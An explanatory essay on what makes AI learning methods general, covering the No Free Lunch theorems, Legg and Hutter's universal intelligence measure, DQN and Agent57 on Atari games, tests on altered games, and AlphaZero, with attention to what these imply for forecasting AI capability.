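# General learning algorithms and what they imply for forecasting AI capability

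## What makes a learning method general

A learning method, or learning algorithm, is a procedure that turns data or experience into a system that can do a task. Programmers write the procedure for learning instead of writing down how to do the task, as they would in an ordinary program. A learning method is general when the same procedure works on many tasks with little or no change. Since 2013, researchers have published a series of such methods for video games, board games, language and other areas, and many people have treated them as evidence about how soon machines might match humans across most intellectual work. Those arguments depend heavily on the word "general", which refers to several different properties.

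Most of the methods at issue train a neural network. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this over many layers to produce an answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training repeatedly measures the error in each answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The trained system is the set of weights that remains fixed after training stops, and it is distinct from the method that produced it.

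### Three kinds of generality

A learning method is general if it works on many tasks, though it may produce a separate system for each. Suppose a laboratory trains a network to tell bird species apart in photographs, then runs the same code again, from new random weights, on X-rays that doctors have labelled "fracture" or "no fracture". If both attempts succeed, the laboratory has shown generality of method, but neither system is itself general, since the bird network can't detect fractures. DeepMind's AlphaZero is general in this sense because it learned chess, shogi and Go by one method, with a separately trained network for each game.

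A trained system is general if it can do many tasks. For example, a chatbot can use the same weights to translate a letter, find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula and explain a joke.

Generality of adaptation means that a trained system can learn new tasks from a few examples or a little practice. For example, a chatbot has adapted if a user invents a code, shows it four coded words with their plain spellings, and it then decodes a fifth. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an example of a system without this property. Legg and Hutter write that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

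The generality of a learning method, the range of a system's skills, and the speed at which the system learns new ones can vary separately, and forecasts go wrong when they confuse them. A laboratory with a very general method may have only narrow systems. A system with a thousand skills may have learned each one from a separate set of training data and be slow to learn the next.

### Learning from reward

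In the bird example, people supply the right answer for every photograph. In reinforcement learning, the system isn't given right answers. It learns by trial and error from the reward, a number that measures how well it is doing.

Legg and Hutter explain the set-up with a small game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent and the coin-tossing arrangement is the environment. The guess is an action, the sight of the coins on the table is an observation, and the dollar (or nothing) is the reward. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, guessing none or two may win more often, and an agent that keeps count of the results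 can learn this without being told about the bias.

An agent also needs a way to weigh reward now against reward later, and a person has to choose it. The usual choice is a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward *k* steps ahead by γ<sup>k</sup>. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Such an agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter point out that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess.

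The discount rate is a hyperparameter, a setting of the learning method that people choose and training does not change. Other hyperparameters include the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, and the number of layers in the network. The right value can depend on the task, as the horizon does in the two games, so a person who sets a hyperparameter well for a task has put some knowledge of that task into the method. So it matters whether a paper reports using the same settings for every task or new ones for each.

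### What people still supply

Writers often describe a method as learning "from scratch". In the sense that matters here, the phrase means that learning starts from random weights and without human examples of the task. It does not mean that people contribute nothing. A method that is general and learns from scratch may still receive any of the following:

- The rules. A program for a board game may start with the complete list of legal moves and the condition for winning, so that it never has to discover either.
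- A simulator, which is a software copy of the environment. In it a system can play millions of rounds cheaply and lose most of them without harm. Chess has a perfect simulator; running a company has none.
- The reward. Someone has to decide what counts as success and write code that detects it. That takes a few lines for a won game and is very hard for good legal advice.
- The input format. People decide which numbers reach the network (a tidy grid of pieces, or a camera image of the board) and which actions it can take.
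- Tuning. Researchers try out many hyperparameters and keep what works. A method that runs unchanged on fifty tasks may owe its settings to a long search on some of those fifty.
- Compute, meaning processor time. If a method needs a large data centre for each new task, its generality is real but expensive.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue that many standard learning algorithms are specified to take two inputs, data and a model. The model is a limited set of candidate explanations from which the algorithm picks, and it carries an assumption about the problem. On their account, the algorithm itself can be entirely generic because the person who applies it supplies this assumption each time.

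### The No Free Lunch theorems

The No Free Lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, rule out a method that learns well on every possible problem from data alone. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) covers learning from labelled examples. It shows that if every possible way of labelling the inputs counts equally, and answers are scored only as right or wrong, then every learning algorithm has the same average error on inputs it has not seen.

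In a small example, three inputs, A, B and C, are each labelled "yes" or "no", which gives eight possible labellings. A learner is given the labels of A and B and predicts the label of C. One learner, the follower, predicts the label that A and B share, or "yes" if they differ. Another, the contrarian, always predicts the opposite.

| A (seen) | B (seen) | C (unseen) | Follower's guess | Contrarian's guess |
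|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Each learner is right in four of the eight rows. A cleverer learner would do no better, because whatever labels it sees for A and B, exactly two rows fit them, one where C is "yes" and one where C is "no". Any guess about C is right in only one of those two rows.

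Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search, where an algorithm tries one candidate solution after another and looks for the one with the lowest cost. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here *f* is a problem, which assigns a cost to every candidate; *m* is the number of different candidates tried so far; and *d<sub>m</sub>* is the list of costs found. The sum runs over all possible problems. Across all of them, the two algorithms produce any given list of costs equally often, so any advantage one has on some problems is exactly offset by a disadvantage on the rest. A search that moves towards lower costs therefore does no better on average than one that moves towards higher costs.

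### Why general methods work anyway

The theorems are correct, and general methods exist. Both can be true because the theorems "count each way equally". In the table, A and B carry no information about C, since "yes" and "no" remain equally likely for C in every case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, observe that weighting all labellings equally assumes a world in which learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gives no good reason to think ours is such a world. Without that assumption, we can say only that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This means no method is universal, but a method may still be good at everything anyone cares about.

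In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether real tasks resemble the coin-toss world. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program with a loop prints them. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The chance that a random string can be compressed by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 524,000. If real datasets were like the typical labelling in Wolpert's average, hardly any of them would compress.

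Goldblum and colleagues showed that the labels in many real datasets can be compressed. They used trained networks as compressors, since a network that predicts labels better than chance lets the labels be stored in less space, even counting the space needed to describe the network. This worked on most of the tables of data they tried and on two standard sets of labelled images. They also took tables from unrelated fields, including records of advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged the columns as if they were pixels, and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned, and the researchers proved bounds on their error that accounted for most of their performance. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences generated by a simple formula than to more complex ones, and untrained language models with random weights also favoured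 the simpler sequences.

One method can work in many fields, plausibly because real tasks from different fields share a kind of simplicity and neural networks tend towards simple answers. Goldblum and colleagues add that some choices people make, such as using a small network when data are scarce, could be automated, since picking the best of many models on held-out data reduces accuracy only slightly.

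It is less clear how far this answers Wolpert. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. On his reading, the theorems establish that performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems it meets, and pointing out that real problems are not uniformly random does not tell anyone which algorithm matches them. Wolpert and Macready had already argued that the existence of structure justifies an algorithm only if the algorithm reflects that particular structure. The compression results supply some of the missing evidence, but they come from datasets that people had already collected and labelled, presumably because they expected something in them to be predictable. The results are therefore weaker evidence about tasks nobody has yet turned into a dataset.

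### A score for generality

If generality is a matter of degree, it would help to have a scale. The best-known proposal starts from an informal definition that Legg and Hutter distilled from dozens of earlier ones: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

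The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter define as any rule that takes the history of actions, observations and rewards so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
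- *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of that environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand and one of 30 bits about one in a billion.
- Υ (upsilon) is the score, the sum over all environments of weight times expected reward.

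Deep Blue scores poorly on this scale. It gets a very high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation. The learner takes that action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment. An agent on this scale can be either a trained system with fixed weights or a learning method that starts afresh in each environment, so we can't tell from a high score alone which kind of generality produced it.

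Nobody can compute the score. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the deeper obstacle is *K*, the length of the shortest program for something. Finding it requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those never stop running. No procedure can determine in every case whether a program will eventually halt (the halting problem), so we can't always rule out that a shorter program, still running, will produce the right output. Legg and Hutter accept this and present Υ as a definition to approximate.

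In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness estimated the measure by generating random programs in a minimal programming language with eight basic instructions, treating each program as an environment, letting the agent interact with it and averaging the rewards. Short programs turn up more often in random sampling, so the average already gives them more weight. To deal with the halting problem, they discarded any program that ran past 1,000 steps in a single round; about 90 per cent stayed within the limit. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the measure's infinite sum with a finite list of tasks and a chosen weight for each. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), part of a related line of tests built on sequence puzzles, proposes a language model as the machine that defines complexity.

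The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to have little effect. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect can be large. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that attains the highest possible score by construction, and built a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from one fixed routine brings zero reward for ever. An AIXI that plans with that machine sticks to the routine, however pointless, as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from it. Changing the reference machine used in the measure can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

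The preference for simplicity has drawn criticism too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance over a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation, as the basis for weighting them. François Chollet's later measure of intelligence focuses on how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how much it can do. All these proposals need someone to decide which tasks count and for how much, and a forecaster who calls a method general has also made that decision, usually without writing it down.

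### Two questions for a forecast

Forecasters want to know whether a method that succeeds on one group of tasks will succeed on others. Wolpert and Macready warned that results on a few sample problems are a poor guide to other problems, and mathematically, without further assumptions, they are no guide at all. A forecaster therefore needs some reason to think that the new tasks resemble the first ones in the ways the method exploits. Shared simplicity is one such reason. The list of human inputs suggests where the inference may fail. For example, a method that has mastered fifty games with perfect simulators and clear rewards has not yet been tested on a task that lacks both.

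A forecaster may also want to know how a trained system will behave in a setting that differs from its training in a way that matters for the task. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish this from the subject of the No Free Lunch theorems. A system that has learned its problem well can still fail on inputs unlike those it trained on, which is different from a method failing to learn the problem in the first place. The fracture network may be excellent at the hospital that supplied its X-rays but unreliable at another with a different machine, and knowing that the same method also learned to recognise birds would not help a forecaster predict this.

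Legg and Hutter use a story to show how hard the second problem can be. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying "yes". After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says "yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, the man responds to "yes" by pulling out a gun and shooting. Legg and Hutter argue that "yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. But someone trying to predict how the player would fare could not have foreseen the shooting from the first twelve rounds, even though the player had answered correctly in all of them.

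## The deep Q-network, one method for 49 Atari games

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself (self-play) and came to play better than the best humans. It used a small neural network to estimate how good each position was. Other researchers later tried the same approach on chess, Go and checkers, with less success. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), this led many people to believe that the approach worked only in backgammon. The usual explanation was the dice, because random rolls push a program into positions it would not have chosen, so it explores more of the game. The rolls may also make the value of a position change more smoothly from one move to the next.

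The explanation fitted the evidence of the time, but it was a poor guide to what self-play could do. AlphaZero later mastered chess and Go by self-play, though with much larger networks, far more compute and a search through possible moves. Nobody in the 1990s could tell from the results whether the failures were due to the games or to the computers and networks then available. A forecaster who took TD-Gammon as proof of a general method would have looked wrong for about twenty years, until later results showed that the failures had not proved the method narrow.

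Theory also discouraged people, because researchers had shown that Q-learning, a method related to the one in TD-Gammon, could become unstable when combined with a neural network. Its estimates could grow without limit instead of settling. Most of the field turned to simpler, linear estimators with better mathematical guarantees. In 2013 a team at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following year, went back to neural networks and tried them on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s.

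### From pixels to action values

The team called its system a deep Q-network, or DQN. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2015), describes it most fully.

A program converts each colour image of the screen to an 84 by 84 grid of brightness values. The network takes the last four grids as input, because a single still image does not show which way a ball is moving. It has one output for each action the game allows (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each output is an action value, an estimate of the total discounted reward the agent can collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent plays by taking the action with the highest value. During training it also takes random actions, every time at first and one time in ten after the first million frames, so that it tries actions whose estimated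 values are still low.

Nobody tells the network the true action values, so it has to learn from a target that it partly computes itself:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the situation that followed, *a′* ranges over the actions possible there, and *Q* is the network's estimate of an action's value. The discount rate γ was 0.99, and θ<sup>−</sup> is a slightly out-of-date copy of the network's weights. The formula comes from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the reward it brings and the value of the best action available next.

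Suppose that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the network estimates the value of moving left at 5.0. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the network's highest estimate for any action on the next screen is 4.6. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 4.6, or about 5.55. The estimate was 0.55 too low, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of that gap. Early targets are mostly guesses by the network, but they include actual rewards, and when a game ends the target is just the last reward. Over many updates, accurate values spread backwards from the rewards to the actions that led to them.

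Two additions kept this process stable. The first, experience replay, stores the most recent million frames of play and trains the network on small random batches of them. Successive screens are almost identical, so the network learns little from training on them in order. Training in order can also create a feedback loop. If the network currently favours moving left, nearly all its new data comes from the left side of the screen. Random batches reduce both problems by mixing old and new situations.

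The second is the target network, which the team added in 2015. Raising the estimated value of an action on one screen tends to raise the estimates for the next, similar screen. That raises the target, so the estimates can keep rising. To prevent this, the program computes targets with a separate copy of the network, which it refreshes only after a fixed number of updates. Mnih and colleagues found that performance fell when they switched off either addition.

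### Seven games, then 49

The 2013 test covered seven games, with 10 million frames of training on each. The human scores are those of an expert player after about two hours on each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN (average) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
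| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the expert on three games. It beat all earlier learning methods on six, all but Space Invaders, where an evolutionary method scored higher in its single best game. DQN fell far short of the expert on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to the need for strategies that extend over long periods. The settings were the same for every game except Space Invaders. The agent normally saw only every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so the team used every third frame there.

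By 2015 the test covered 49 games and no longer needed the exception. DQN scored higher than the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them. To compare it with a human, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the tester's score is 100 per cent, DQN scored above 75 per cent on 29 games, which the team counted as human level. It reached 100 per cent on 23 games.

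Each network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, which is more than 450 times the tester's two hours of practice. The agent's best results relative to the tester were in Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball went behind the bricks and destroyed many of them without further effort from the agent.

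Montezuma's Revenge came last of the 49, just below Private Eye. In such games a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward. Until then every *r* in the target formula is zero, so training can't show which actions are better, and the agent can reach the first reward only by luck. A player who picks at random from 18 actions has a chance of about one in 3.6 trillion of making ten particular choices in a row. Players can recover from some wrong moves in real games, but over hundreds of actions the odds are still negligible. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started training from points that human players had reached, and scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye improved substantially. This suggests that finding rewards was a large part of the problem, but the agent was no longer learning from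 scratch.

The discount rate may also have hurt DQN in slow games. At a rate of 0.99, an agent in effect plans about 100 decisions ahead. DQN makes one decision every four frames, so 100 decisions cover less than seven seconds of play.

### What DeepMind claimed

The *Nature* paper calls a single algorithm for many varied tasks "a central goal of general artificial intelligence", citing Legg and Hutter's work on universal intelligence. Shane Legg also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, which presents DQN as the first artificial agent "capable of learning to excel at a diverse array of challenging tasks". In *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post published the same week, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called DQN "a general purpose learning agent". They hoped this kind of algorithm would help scientists make sense of large datasets in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics, and imagined asking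 a Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

These results concern the generality of the learning method, since the team trained a separate network for each game and the one that excelled at Boxing could not play Pong. The evidence that the method was general was good, because the researchers chose the hyperparameters by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and left them unchanged for the other 44. They also listed what they had supplied: a type of network suited to images, the score, the number of available actions, and the number of lives left. During training they cut every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scoring. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still describes the step from pixels to policy as a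 major achievement.

The hopes for science and travel planning went beyond this evidence. DQN's success on the 44 games not used to tune it was a much better reason to expect success on a fiftieth Atari game than on a task like planning a backpacking trip, which lacks the running score and simulator that all 49 games have.

### The 2016 forecasts and Agent57

A year after the *Nature* paper, a survey asked machine-learning researchers when such progress would come. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported answers from 352 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Each person saw only some of the questions, and three of those concerned Atari or similar games:

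- Beating professional game testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge. The 38 people who answered put the date for a 50 per cent chance at 8.8 years, or early 2025.
- Beating human novices on half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. The median was 6.6 years, or about the start of 2023.
- Playing a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than 10 minutes, with training on other games allowed. The median was 12.4 years, or late 2028.

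In March 2020, less than four years after the survey, DeepMind announced a system that met the first of these. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in what was by then the usual Atari test. Earlier methods had beaten those scores on nearly as many games. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, was above human level on 51 games and had a higher average score than Agent57, but it did no better than random play in Venture.

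Agent57 addresses the two weaknesses that hurt DQN. It gets a bonus for reaching situations that are new to it, either within the current game or over its whole training, which helps it find distant rewards. To cope with slow games, it learns 32 policies with different discount rates and weights on the bonus, and a controller tries them and favours whichever has scored best recently. The discount rates run from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the highest corresponds to a horizon of about 10,000 steps.

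Skiing shows why one fixed discount rate would not work for every game. The player must pass through every gate on a slope, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, and the reward arrives only at the end. An earlier agent, R2D2, beat the human score in Skiing when Badia and colleagues set its discount rate to 0.9999, but that setting made it very unstable across the full set of games. With a method like R2D2, a person would have to choose the rate for each game. Agent57's controller makes that choice, so the method finds for itself a piece of task knowledge that people used to supply.

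Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed. Later work sharply reduced the amount of play needed. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), an agent called MEME averaged about 862,000 points in Asterix after 200 million frames. Agent57 had about 2,800 after 1 billion frames and 763,000 after 90 billion. In Alien, however, MEME's 41,000 points were far below Agent57's final 253,000.

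The early arrival of the first milestone is weak evidence that researchers underestimate progress in general. A 50 per cent date of 2025 still allows a substantial chance of arrival by 2020. The date also depends on how the answers are combined. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a different method on the same survey and got late 2033. On average, the respondents expected 3.92 of the survey's milestones to be reached by the start of 2022. By that paper's count, two were, Atari and poker. The difference was within the range of chance, but if anything it suggests that the respondents overestimated progress.

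Agent57 also had no bearing on the second question, about speed of learning. EfficientZero, a method from 2021, cut the practice needed to about two hours a game, still six times the 20 minutes in the question.

### Altered games

DQN and Agent57 were tested on the same games they had been trained on. Other researchers changed the games slightly after training and measured how well agents could still play.

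Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) did this with Breakout in *Schema Networks*. They trained A3C, a later method from DeepMind, on the ordinary game. A3C then averaged 0.60 points a game when they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and 9.55 when they put a wall in the middle of the screen. Their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects, scored 41.42 and 35.22. The comparison has problems, because A3C trained for only 200,000 frames and the paper gives no score for it on ordinary Breakout, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered its score. Their system was also given a description of the objects on screen, although A3C scored only 11.10 and 8.00 when it was given similar information.

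Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, ran a better-controlled test on DQN itself. Many Atari cartridges came with alternative versions of the game, which the designers had included to entertain people. The researchers trained DQN on the default version for 50 million frames and then tested it on the alternatives without more training. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on each alternative for the same number of frames.

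| Altered version | Trained on the default | Trained on the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic, with buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout, bricks hidden until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, aliens hidden until hit | 179.0 | 518.0 |
| HERO, start at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

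In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the same strategy, going up and avoiding the cars, works in every version. DQN scored 31.4 on the default version, close to the best possible, and half that on a version in which some cars change speed. Farebrother and colleagues also tested the network at intervals during training. In the versions with extra traffic, its score rose and then fell while its score on the default version held up, which suggests that it was increasingly fitting the details of the default version.

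What DQN learned on one version of a game could still help it on another. The researchers retrained DQN with standard techniques that discourage a network from relying on a few details, then trained it on the new version for another 50 million frames. In the Freeway version with buses, it scored 25.4, compared with 7.5 for a network trained only on that version for 100 million frames.

Some of these alternatives are harder than the default, so a lower score might reflect the difficulty of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested agents on easier versions of games. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, which exposes agents that have learned to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the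 ball. Across 17 games, every type of agent tested, including DQN, lost a significant part of its score on the altered versions. People adapted far better in a study with 128 participants, who had 10 to 15 minutes of practice before their first test. Despite this loss, IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the other pixel-based agents tested, still averaged above the expert human score on the altered games.

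## AlphaZero, one method for chess, shogi and Go

DQN picks each action directly from its network's estimates, without looking ahead. That was enough for Breakout, but in chess or Go a natural-looking move can let the opponent force a win ten moves later. Strong programs therefore search, trying out sequences of moves before choosing one to play. Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind combined neural networks, search and self-play in four systems: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each of the last three worked without something that people had supplied to its predecessor.

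### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround the most territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo depended on people's knowledge of Go. DeepMind trained one network to imitate the moves of human experts before improving it by self-play, and programmers designed some of the input features by hand. To judge a position, AlphaGo combined a second network's estimate of who would win with the results of rollouts, fast games that a simpler program played out to the end.

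*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero. Unlike the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, it started from random weights, took in only the recent positions of the stones, used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and had no rollouts. After three days of training, it beat that earlier version by 100 games to 0.

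It is tempting to conclude that human examples had been holding AlphaGo back, and one comparison supports this. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. However, the 100–0 score also reflects a better network. When the researchers trained several designs on the same set of games, a newer type of image-recognition network raised playing strength by over 600 points on the Elo scale, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. (On this scale, a player with a lead of 200 points wins about 75 per cent of the time.)

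AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it used AlphaGo Zero's network design and training method, though it started from human games and kept the handmade features and rollouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero still contained knowledge of Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so the program trained on all eight versions of each position. Its design also allowed for only wins and losses, and DeepMind had tuned its search settings for Go.

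In December 2017 Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed these devices and called the result AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). They applied it to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Pawns move only forward, so the symmetries of Go don't hold in chess or shogi, and AlphaZero doesn't use them in any game. It predicts the expected result, which allows for draws. It also drops AlphaGo Zero's requirement that each new version of the network beat the best earlier one before generating training games.

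### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes in a position *s* and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and *v* is the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights.

The program uses these outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average for every move on the path. At each position along the way, the simulation follows the move with the highest total of

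$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value found so far after move *a*, *P* is the network's probability for that move, and *N* is the number of simulations that have included it. The sum under the root is the total number of simulations for all moves from that position. The constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high *P* and a low *N*, and it shrinks as *N* grows.

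Suppose White has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it values the position at 0.1, slightly better than a draw. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times, with average values of 0.05, 0.20 and 0. If *c*<sub>puct</sub> is 1, the total for A is 0.05 + 0.6 × 10/61, or about 0.15. The total for B is about 0.30 and for C about 0.09, so the next simulation follows B.

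AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move in training. Suppose it tries A 104 times, B 684 times and C 12 times. Dividing these counts by 800 gives the search probabilities **π** of 0.13, 0.855 and 0.015. The network favoured A, but the search has found that B is better.

The program now picks a move at random in proportion to **π**, so it will probably play B. It does the same for Black, then for White again, and so on until the game ends. If White wins, the result *z* is +1 for White's positions and −1 for Black's; a draw counts as 0. The program stores every position together with its **π** and *z*. Training then takes batches of 4,096 stored positions and adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

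$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- The first term is the squared gap between the actual result and the network's estimate. In the example it is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. Reducing it makes the network better at judging who will win.
- The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. The program multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. This gives about 1.13 in the example. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.46 if the network gave exactly the search's probabilities, so training pushes the network towards B.
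- The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant *c* (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit accidents of particular games.

The updated network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. In practice, self-play and training run at the same time. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches each for chess, shogi and Go.

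The cycle improves the network because the network plays much better with search than alone. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Training teaches the network to immediately prefer the moves that the search needed hundreds of simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses. The results of finished games tie the value estimates to real wins and losses, much as the game score did for DQN.

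### Four hours on 5,000 chips

Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's strength during training in games played at one second per move. In chess, it passed Stockfish, the 2016 winner of a leading computer championship, after 4 hours. In shogi, it passed Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, in less than 2 hours. In Go, it took 8 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The short training times of self-taught systems soon became part of an argument about how suddenly machine capability might rise.

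AlphaZero could train in hours because DeepMind used so much hardware. It generated the games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, and trained on them with 64 second-generation TPUs. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. During its full nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero played 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

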